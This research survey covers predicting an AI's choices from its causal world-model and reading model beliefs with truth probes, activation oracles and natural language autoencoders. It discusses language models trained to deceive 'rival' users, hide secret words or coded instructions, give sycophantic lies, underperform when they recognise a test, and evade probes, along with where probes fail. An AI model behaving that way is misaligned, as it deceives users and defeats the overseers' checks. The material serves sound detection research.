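Bellot and colleagues describe the AI's world-model as a structural causal model. Their medical example has three observed variables: the treatment D, the blood pressure Z and the result Y, which is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. A hidden variable U stands for everything else about the patient. The model gives the probability of each value of U and has one equation for each observed variable, which calculates it from U and any other observed variables it depends on. No variable depends on itself, even indirectly. To represent a drug that fixes blood pressure at Z = 1, one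 replaces the equation for Z with Z = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Bellot and colleagues use the model to describe the AI's behaviour and don't claim that anything inside the AI resembles it.

An AI is "grounded" in an environment if its model gives the true probabilities there for every decision it could make. If V stands for all the observed variables, P_d for their true probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in the AI's model, grounding means that

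P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every d.

This assumption is reasonable for an AI that learned by trial and error in the environment. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the AI makes the decision with the highest expected Y in its own model. The observer needs data on every decision, so the AI must have tried each treatment at least occasionally.

The AI is "weakly predictable" in a new environment if an observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever grounded model the AI has. It is "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one. When only two decisions are possible, weak and strong predictability are the same.

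Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when the new environment fixes a variable Z at a value z. An observer can rule out a decision d* if its best possible result is still worse than the worst possible result of some other decision d. In the simplest case, the AI knows nothing about individual patients before it chooses. Fixing Z at z changes nothing for patients who already had that value, so a grounded model must be right about them. For all the other patients, it could predict anything from no recoveries to complete success. The observer can therefore rule out d* if

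E_d[Y | z] P_d(z) > E_d*[Y | z] P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z),

where E_d[Y | z] is the average result of decision d among patients with Z = z, and P_d(z) is their share of all patients.

The AI may first see some context c, such as the patient's age. Let s_d be the share of all patients who have both context c and Z = z after decision d, let e_d be their average result, and let m_d be the share of all patients whose Z would change. The condition is then

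e_d s_d / (s_d + m_d) > (e_d* s_d* + m_d*) / (s_d* + m_d*).

The denominators allow for the possibility that every patient whose Z changes ends up in context c. If no pair of decisions meets the condition, the observer can't rule out any decision, because each one is the best in some grounded model.

### The medical example in full

Bellot and colleagues number the treatments, so A from the introduction is treatment 0 and B is treatment 1. There are five equally common types of patient, one for each value of U. The table shows which types recover according to each model. Each pair of answers gives the result of treatment 0 first and treatment 1 second.

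| Type (U) | Usual Z | Recovers normally, both models | Recovers with Z fixed at 1, first model | Recovers with Z fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| 2 | 0 | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

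An AI with either model prescribes treatment 1 to ordinary patients. Both models also give the same cure rates for each blood pressure group. Among patients with Z = 1, treatment 0 cures half and treatment 1 cures everyone. Among those with Z = 0, each treatment cures a third. Hospital records contain only the treatment, the blood pressure and the result, so they fit both models equally well.

When a second drug holds blood pressure at Z = 1, nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who had that value anyway. The models differ on the other three types, so an AI with the first model still prescribes treatment 1, while an AI with the second switches to treatment 0.

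The theorem gives the full range of possibilities. Types 1 and 4 make up 0.4 of the patients. Treatment 1 cures both, so its success rate with Z fixed must be between 0.4 and 1, depending on what happens to everyone else. Treatment 0 cures only type 4, so its rate must be between 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't tell which treatment is better. The second model gives the minimum of −0.4, and the first gives 0.6. The records narrow the range a little, since without them the advantage could be as low as −1.

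### Why the two theorems are compatible

This example is compatible with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which implies that a competent AI's choices reveal its world-model. Both medical AIs could pass the researchers' test. If each patient is treated as one step, in which the AI chooses a treatment and the next state is a blood pressure and a result, the probabilities in the table of transitions are exactly the ones on which the two models agree. If experimenters asked the AIs to bet on how many of the next 20 patients would recover, both would make the same bets.

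Each AI therefore contains an accurate world-model in Richens and colleagues' sense. They would still choose differently for patients on the second drug, because the table has no entries for those patients. If prescribing the second drug were one of the AI's actions, the table would include it, and an AI that did well at goals involving the drug would need the right figures.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose an action usually produces smoke and fire together. An agent can plan very well if it knows how often this happens, even if it doesn't know which causes the other. It needs to know which is the cause only when something changes the relationship, for example when someone brings in a smoke machine.

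Richens and Everitt had already proved a companion result for new environments in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). An agent that performs well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, and a perfect agent must have learned an exact one. The medical example is consistent with this result too, because neither the hospital nor its AI has any experience of the second drug. Only one of the two models can be right about that drug, so at least one of the AIs would do badly after a shift to using it and wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions.

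### What would narrow the possibilities

The most direct method is to tell the AI about the new conditions and watch what it chooses. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains how varying a change gradually can turn such choices into numbers. Suppose the hospital tells the AI that a share α of patients take the second drug, without saying which ones, and asks for one treatment for everybody. In the first model, treatment 1 is better whatever α is. In the second, it has an advantage of 0.2 among ordinary patients and a disadvantage of 0.4 among those on the drug, so its overall advantage is

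0.2(1 − α) − 0.4α = 0.2 − 0.6α.

This is zero when α is one third. An AI with the second model would switch to treatment 0 at that point, and the hospital could calculate the disadvantage of 0.4 from where the switch occurs. The hospital could do this before any patient had taken the two drugs together, provided the AI's answers to hypothetical questions matched what it would actually do.

The hospital could also learn more from ordinary records if more patients already had the new blood pressure. Suppose treatment 0 still cured half of the patients with Z = 1 and treatment 1 still cured all of them, but these patients made up a share q of the total instead of 0.4. The worst possible advantage of treatment 1 would be q − (0.5q + 1 − q), or 1.5q − 1. If q were above two thirds, this would be positive, and the hospital could be sure that a grounded AI would keep prescribing treatment 1.

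Experience in more environments helps in a similar way. Suppose the new conditions fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 30% of ordinary patients already have both of those values. A grounded model could predict anything for the other 70%. If the AI is also grounded in an environment that fixes only blood pressure, and 70% of patients there have the specified diet, only 30% remain in doubt. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds from several environments are tighter than those from one.

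The AI also needs to know how the environment has changed. If someone tells it only that blood pressure now works differently, its past behaviour gives no information about what it will choose. Data on the new patients can make its choices somewhat more predictable. In one version of the medical example, the AI moves to an older population where 90% of patients have Z = 1 and blood pressure may have different causes. The advantage of treatment 1 is at least −0.55, but the advantage of treatment 0 could be as low as −1, so the hospital can't rule out either treatment.

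Knowledge of causes can help even without new data. If no hidden trait affected both blood pressure and recovery, the recovery of patients who happened to have Z = 1 would show how everyone else would respond to the second drug. Treatment 1 would then cure all patients on that drug, and treatment 0 would cure half. Both models in the example would be wrong, because in each, patients with naturally good blood pressure respond differently from the rest. But the hospital could use this to predict the AI's choice only if it knew that the AI's model included the same assumption.

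Some beliefs remain hidden however many ordinary records an observer has. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have had the same result as a member of another group. Suppose the people in one group average 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI might believe that they would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 in the other group. An observer can't prove from its behaviour that it considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them even roughly fair.

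### What neither theorem settles

Neither theorem shows which concepts a machine uses. Experimenters write the goals and variables in their own terms, so the recovered model is in those terms too. A robot that represented the friction in the hinges and had no concept of a door could make the same bets as one that thought about doors. QT-1 could give a perfect table of how the station's dials respond to its controls while believing that it served the Master. Levine asks whose concepts a recovered model uses, and gives Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents as a first answer. But Wentworth and Lorell guarantee a translation only for concepts that meet their conditions.

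The model may not exist as a separate thing inside the machine. Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy, the rule that links its situation and goal to its actions, contains the information. They accept that their result doesn't show whether an agent uses a world-model to plan. A machine that looked up every bet in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem, much as Block's machine could hold a conversation by looking up its replies.

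Both theorems also depend on knowing the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent pursues the goals it receives, and Bellot and colleagues begin by assuming that its goal is for patients to recover. Levine points out that the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of model and goal. Suppose a medical AI had the first model but counted giving treatment 1 to someone on the second drug as being as bad as losing one recovery. It would behave normally with ordinary patients and switch to treatment 0 when α reached one third, exactly like an AI with the second model whose only goal was to cure people. A hospital could not tell by varying α whether the AI had a wrong goal or a different world-model.

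Bellot and colleagues can relax this assumption if the AI's real aim is close to the intended one. Suppose the AI has its own measure of health, by which at least 90% of the patients who recover count as healthy, whatever their treatment and blood pressure. The lower bounds on the two treatments' advantages then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the hospital knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to −1, and the records are useless for prediction. The bounds also fell, to about −0.55 and −0.88, when Bellot and colleagues allowed the probabilities in the AI's model to differ slightly from the true ones (by a total variation distance of up to 0.1).

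Current AI systems may not fully meet the theorems' conditions. A coding agent does not see the full state of the computers and people it deals with, and others' actions change its environment. A model that recognises a test may also not try its best, and its bets would then misrepresent what it knows.

The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of states. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, each of which needs its own series of bets. An environment with 10,000 states and the same 5 actions has 500 million. Richens and Everitt's method for new environments also assumes that the experimenter can read the agent's exact probability of choosing each action. In practice, experimenters usually see only one choice at a time, and Levine lists the number of experiments needed in that case as an open problem.

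## Reading beliefs with probes

Behavioural tests of a world-model become unmanageable as the number of states grows, and they often can't distinguish a wrong world-model from a wrong goal. Developers who can see a network's activations can instead train a linear probe to tell whether the model represents a statement as true, then compare the probe's readings with the model's answers. A reliable probe would provide much of the information that a direct translator would, meaning a reporter that answers from what the machine itself represents.

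### How to fit and score a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard method. They took 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and fed them to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model with 32 layers. At each layer they recorded the 4,096 activations at the final full stop, where the model has had a chance to process the whole sentence. If h is this list of numbers minus its average over the training statements, the probe's estimate of the probability that a statement is true is

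p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The product w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ turns it into a number p between 0 and 1. Training on 1,116 of the statements adjusts the weights until p is high for true statements and low for false ones. The other 478 statements test the trained probe. Researchers call w a "truth direction" because the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

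The usual score for a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the probe gives a higher number to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Suppose a probe gives three true statements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement has the higher number in five of the six possible true-false pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

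A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A probe that scores 0 ranks every false statement above every true one. Reversing its readings would make it a perfect truth detector, so a score near 0 doesn't mean that the information is missing.

### Finding truth without labels

People can label only the statements whose truth they know, and they most need a probe for the others. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. If p⁺ and p⁻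 are the probe's readings for the two texts, training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. The formula does not depend on which statements are true.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had been given wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggested that the model still represented the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

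*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested CCS and a newer type of probe trained with labels, and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. The newer probe had learned only from sentences without negation, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences with "not". They also object that many properties besides truth are consistent under negation, such as being believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected this property instead of truth would be a kind of human simulator.

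Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the formula gives a perfect score of zero to a probe for any yes-or-no property of questions, including whether a question contains the letter q. If h is 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, a probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term [h − h]², which is zero. The second term is also zero because one of the two readings is always 0.

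The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. But Farquhar and colleagues found that training often does find probes like this. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's.

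### Models trained to give wrong answers

To test whether a probe can find the truth behind a false answer, researchers need a model that gives false answers but represents the correct ones internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice but makes systematic errors when it mentions Bob. When an addition question mentions Bob, for instance, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 69 as the answer to 34 + 25.

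Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check only simple answers from a model that behaves well. Measured against the truth, a probe trained to follow Bob scored an average AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

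The result is encouraging, but the models had at most 12 billion parameters and most had gone through only a light form of fine-tuning. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the best method recovered 69% of the gap instead of 76%. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, but those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking what Bob would say. Mallen and colleagues noted that this may be because the correct answer and the model's output are the same in Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on those prompts could be tracking either.

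### Perfect aliasing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The user also supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, which changes on every trial so that a probe can't succeed by predicting which letter comes next.

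| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A developer would naturally fit a truth probe on the ally trials, where the model is compliant. The bit and the prescribed answer are identical on every one of those trials, so training a probe to read either one is the same calculation and produces the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between the two labels "perfect aliasing". More ally trials wouldn't help, because their labels would match too.

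Now suppose the developer uses this probe on rival trials. Let s₁ be its reading on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and s₀ its reading on one where the bit is 0. As a detector of the truth, its AUROC is

A(truth) = Pr(s₁ > s₀) + ½ Pr(s₁ = s₀).

When the user is a rival, the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0. As a detector of the prescribed answer, the same probe therefore has an AUROC of

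A(answer) = Pr(s₀ > s₁) + ½ Pr(s₁ = s₀).

One reading must be higher than the other or the two must be equal, so the probabilities of these three cases add up to one. Adding the two scores gives

A(truth) + A(answer) = 1.

A truth probe that scores 0.1 on a deceptive model scores 0.9 when graded against the prescribed answers instead. This follows from the labels alone and holds for any model at any layer, so the low score can't show by itself that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

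### What happened in the game

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with rewards for telling allies the truth and deceiving rivals. The trained model gave a false answer on every rival trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials over three training runs. Jayabahu then fitted another probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label. This probe's AUROC on the same held-out trials was 1.000 in all three runs.

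The score of 0.006 already implied that the information was there, since reversing the first probe would have given 0.994. But a reversed probe would presumably be wrong about allies. The mixed probe's advantage is that it was trained to give one reading that is right for both kinds of user. Jayabahu didn't keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so the experiment doesn't confirm that this training succeeded.

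When two labels are perfectly aliased, a probe may follow either one. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 as truth detectors. Even two probes that appear perfect on honest trials can disagree. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, in several different wordings, without changing its weights. For one wording, a probe fitted on that wording's ally trials and a probe fitted earlier on another wording both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the rival trials, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. A developer who refitted the probe for each wording might have concluded that this instruction made the model hide the truth.

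These results come from a game with one-character answers, which are very different from a deceptive conversation. The mixed probe was also trained on about twice as much data as the other (700 trials instead of about 350), including some labelled lies. Jayabahu didn't compare the two probes with equal amounts of data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. A developer whose model has never been caught lying may also have no labelled lies to train a probe on.

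The most serious limit is that the bit is written in the prompt. The probe may be reading a copy of the prompt that survives to the final layer, which shows little about what the model concluded. Jayabahu tried a harder version in which the model has to infer the bit. One prompt gives the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21, and sets the bit to 1 if the first is shorter. A mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but it was at chance on the inferred bit through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. This is evidence that the probe was not just reading a copy, but none of the models in the harder version deceived rivals reliably, so the main result remains untested for facts that a model has to infer.

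### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Researchers train many deception probes on instructions instead of statements. They tell a model to be honest in one prompt and deceptive in another, have it begin the same factual sentence in both cases, and train the probe to tell the two prompts apart. Such a probe could detect lying or only the instruction to lie.

Jayabahu works out how often these two labels agree. Suppose there are equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, and consider only trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. If the model lies at rate a under the honest instruction and rate b under the deceptive one, the labels agree on a share

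½[(1 − a) + b]

of the trials. In the secret-bit game, Gemma-2-9B always obeyed both instructions, so the share was 1 and no test on those trials could have separated the labels. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives a share of about 78.5%. Disobedience is useful here, because only the remaining trials can show which label the probe follows.

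*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) tested a probe of this type on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses from Gemma-2-9B. The probe's average AUROC was 0.689, but it scored only 0.374 on a set where models are pressured to contradict facts they know. Perfect aliasing might contribute to such failures, but Jayabahu does not claim this and did not reproduce them.

The wording of the instructions mattered more than anything else Natarajan and colleagues varied. Across 2,000 probes, it explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on the worst test set from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. Probes trained directly on examples from the test sets scored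 at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Probes can therefore easily detect a known kind of deception when trained on enough examples, but it is difficult to detect kinds for which nobody has collected examples.

### From one kind of falsehood to another

Truth probes have the same difficulty with simple statements. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain facts about cities and tested them on negated facts such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were almost perfect on the plain facts but scored close to 0 on the negations. They seem to have detected something like whether the city and country belonged together. By the middle layers, probes trained only on plain facts also worked well on negations, which fits the idea that the model first matches the words and then works out what the whole sentence claims.

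The probes failed again when the model had to count, as in the statement that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. All four models in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models might represent the truth of these statements more uniformly.

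A low transfer score can be hard to interpret without knowing what score the wording alone would produce. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of statements that one number is larger than another, with no access to any model. On statements that one number is smaller than another, the classifier got every one wrong, probably because a sentence that begins with a big number tends to be true in the first set and false in the second. Published truth probes had been right 7% of the time on this test for Llama-2-13B and 55% for Llama-2-70B. Although 55% is close to chance, it is far above the 0% from wording alone, so the probe on the larger model was probably using more than the wording.

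Probes transfer better between subjects than between reasons for saying something false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and descriptions of ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to a science question because a user who claims to have a PhD prefers another. Some of these answers may not be lies, since a model could reasonably treat an expert's opinion as evidence.

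The probes also scored about 0.55 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies here because they go against the user's request. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have scored 0 and one that perfectly tracked honesty towards the user would have scored 1, so these probes tracked neither reliably. A single probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on each. It can't have tracked literal truth alone, since the labels in the pretence task were the reverse of literal truth.

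Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for nearly every kind of falsehood and some for only one. This explains why probes in earlier studies sometimes transferred well to new kinds of falsehood and sometimes failed completely. Developers therefore can't assume that a probe that detects a dozen kinds of lie will detect another.

Training a model to lie may produce a different kind of lie from prompting it to. *Did you lie?*, a LessWrong post on lie detectors, reports tests on 13 reasoning models trained to lie. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but every detector that used activations did sharply worse when the lies came from training. Lies that come from training matter most to a developer who worries that training has rewarded convincing answers over true ones.

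Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. If a customer asks whether a car has ever been in an accident and the seller replies that it passed its last inspection, a truth probe would correctly classify the reply as true.

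### Decodable, used and believed

Reports on probes often claim first that a fact can be decoded from a model's activations, then that the model uses the fact, and then that the model believes it. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

To show that a fact is decodable, a probe has to predict it correctly on examples outside its training data and outperform simpler baselines, such as a classifier given only the words. The test also has to include cases where the fact and its likely substitutes have different labels. Jayabahu's mixed probe meets much of this standard for the secret bit. But a fact may be decodable from a model's layers even if the model never uses it.

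Showing that a model uses a fact requires an intervention. If experimenters change the activations that represent the fact, the model's behaviour should change in the way the fact implies, and changes of the same size in random directions should have much less effect. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, did this with a method based on a police technique, in which investigators present true and false details of a crime and look for a suspect's reaction to the true one. The probe reads which of several answers a model recognises as correct. In eight models told to hide answers they could give, it found the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions they couldn't answer.

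When Dingeto added the probe's direction for a wrong answer to the activations, Gemma-2-9B chose that answer 18.9% of the time. Random directions worked 0.5% of the time, and the direction for the answer's letter never worked. This is good evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, though most attempts failed. Dingeto also found that after "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, the probe's readings fell to the level seen for questions whose answers the model doesn't know. The probe can therefore help distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't, but a model trained to evade the probe could defeat it.

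The best direction for reading a fact may be a poor one for changing behaviour. Jayabahu's mixed probe read the bit perfectly, but adding its direction to the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a model that deceived rivals because of an instruction, on trials where the bit was 1, varying the amount of the mixed direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, while the direction from the ally-fitted probe moved it between 16% and 93%. Ying and colleagues similarly found that most directions for a single kind of truth slightly increased Llama-3.1-8B's preference for correct answers, while a direction that read every kind slightly reduced it.

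Despite these results, the Gemma model must have used the bit in some form, or it couldn't have given the opposite answer every time. The probe may have found a copy that plays no part in the answer, or the push may have been too small. A larger push did make a reward-trained Qwen model tell rivals the truth in 57% of trials where the bit was 1. But Jayabahu pushed in the same direction on every trial, which might only have made the model more inclined to answer 1. A better test would change the represented bit from 0 to 1 on some trials and from 1 to 0 on others, and check whether the answers moved in opposite directions.

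Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a representation inside a model as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to be able to answer. It should be coherent, so that a high probe reading for "Paris is in France" comes with a low one for "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence doesn't change the reading. It should be uniform, with the same decoding method working for cities, numbers and people. Finally, the model should use it in producing its output.

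By these standards, the middle layers of current models contain something fairly close to beliefs about simple facts. Probe readings there are accurate, and they remain so when statements are negated or the subject changes. The evidence is much weaker for counting, multi-step arithmetic and sycophantic answers, where a probe trained on one kind of statement often fails on another. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a direction that reverses between subjects as two different codes, so a probe whose readings are inverted on a new subject fails the uniformity condition, even though those readings contain all the information.

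The accuracy condition makes false beliefs particularly hard to find, because researchers check a probe against facts that they and the model should agree on. A reading that differs from the facts normally counts as the probe's mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest establishing a method on settled questions before using it to look for systematic errors. Independent evidence of what a model believes is also hard to get. *Did you lie?* finds that most existing models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. For the 13 new models, the evidence included written reasoning in which the models stated the opposite belief.

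Suppose Powell and Donovan had trained a truth probe on QT-1 using statements about dials and power tubes, and the probe then gave a very low reading for "There are people on Earth". The robot might not believe in Earth, or the probe might not work for statements about planets. To tell which, they could check whether related statements, such as "The beam goes to a place where nobody lives", had consistent readings. They could also raise the reading for "There are people on Earth" and see whether QT-1 began to worry about where the beam was pointing.

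## Translating and changing a model's internal states

A probe can detect only what somebody has collected examples of, and the most important false belief may be one that nobody has imagined. Powell and Donovan, for example, would hardly have thought of training a probe for "The energy converter created us" before QT-1 told them about the Master. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in words. They have also changed activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is the most direct way to learn whether its good behaviour depends on a particular belief.

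### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models. Each oracle started as a copy of the model whose activations it would read.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents a film review as positive. The researcher runs the review through the model and records its activations at two words in layer 18. The oracle's prompt then contains the layer number, two question marks as placeholders, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" While the oracle processes the prompt, the software adds one recorded activation at each placeholder. If h is what the oracle has computed at a placeholder and v is the recorded activation, the oracle continues with

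h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. This keeps the direction of v and gives it the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the software adds (6, 8).

The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that came just before or after the recorded activations, a task that needs no human labels.

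An oracle is more flexible than a linear probe but harder to trust. A probe only multiplies and adds, whereas an oracle is a language model and can guess. It might work out roughly what text produced the activations, then answer from that text as a human reader would, which would make it a kind of human simulator. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this kind of guessing as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. A fair test needs a fact that is in the model and can't be inferred from the prompt, so researchers plant one in the model.

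### Planted facts and secrets

Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people with six facts each, such as a favourite food, and fine-tuned models on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. They then took activations from a prompt containing only "My name is" and the name. Oracles for the open models named the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

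The oracles' low scores may be partly due to the fine-tuned models. These models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A model that names pizza as Maria Silva's favourite food, but can't reliably answer whether pizza is her favourite, hardly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard for belief. Training on invented documents can therefore teach a model to answer some questions about a fact without giving it much of a belief in that fact.

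A harder test uses models trained to hide information that affects their answers. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds in 2025. Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Other Gemma models learned to answer as if the user were a particular gender, but to deny knowing the user's gender if asked. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters learned to follow coded instructions in its prompt without revealing them.

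Cywiński and colleagues had tried five tools that look inside a model and five that don't. The best internal tool for the secret words and the coded instructions was based on the logit lens, which shows what word a middle layer's activations would produce if they went straight to the output. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the logit-lens tool, and the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

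The best method that didn't examine the model's internal states was to give the model the beginning of a user's message, "The secret is...", and let it write the rest. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret and did worse on the third. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompts were good at detecting when a model was inventing facts, so an oracle might add little there.

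Knowing the right answers also helps researchers set up the tool. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each kind of secret and used a separate set of prompts to choose the better one. Training settings could matter even more. An oracle trained on only one of the three kinds of example identified the user's gender 91% of the time with the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and 65% with the second best. A developer investigating a real secret couldn't check which of these choices gave the right answer.

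Oracles can sometimes find a change without being asked a specific question. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models to give dangerous advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They ran an ordinary prompt through each model before and after the fine-tuning, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An investigating agent that read the answers could usually identify the subject of the bad advice. An earlier method worked about as well but needed roughly 100 trial runs to adjust. With the oracle's answers, the agent scored only about 2 out of 5 on a scale where a score above 2 meant it had noticed that something was wrong with the model, and most of the models behaved well on other subjects.

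### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian may say yes because the question makes that answer sound plausible. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and used it to examine new Claude models before their release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

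An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the original activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, the error is

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers.

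The reconstructor learns in the usual way, through small adjustments that reduce this error. The verbaliser affects the error only through the words it produces, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that gave better reconstructions more likely. A penalty discourages descriptions that stray too far from ordinary prose.

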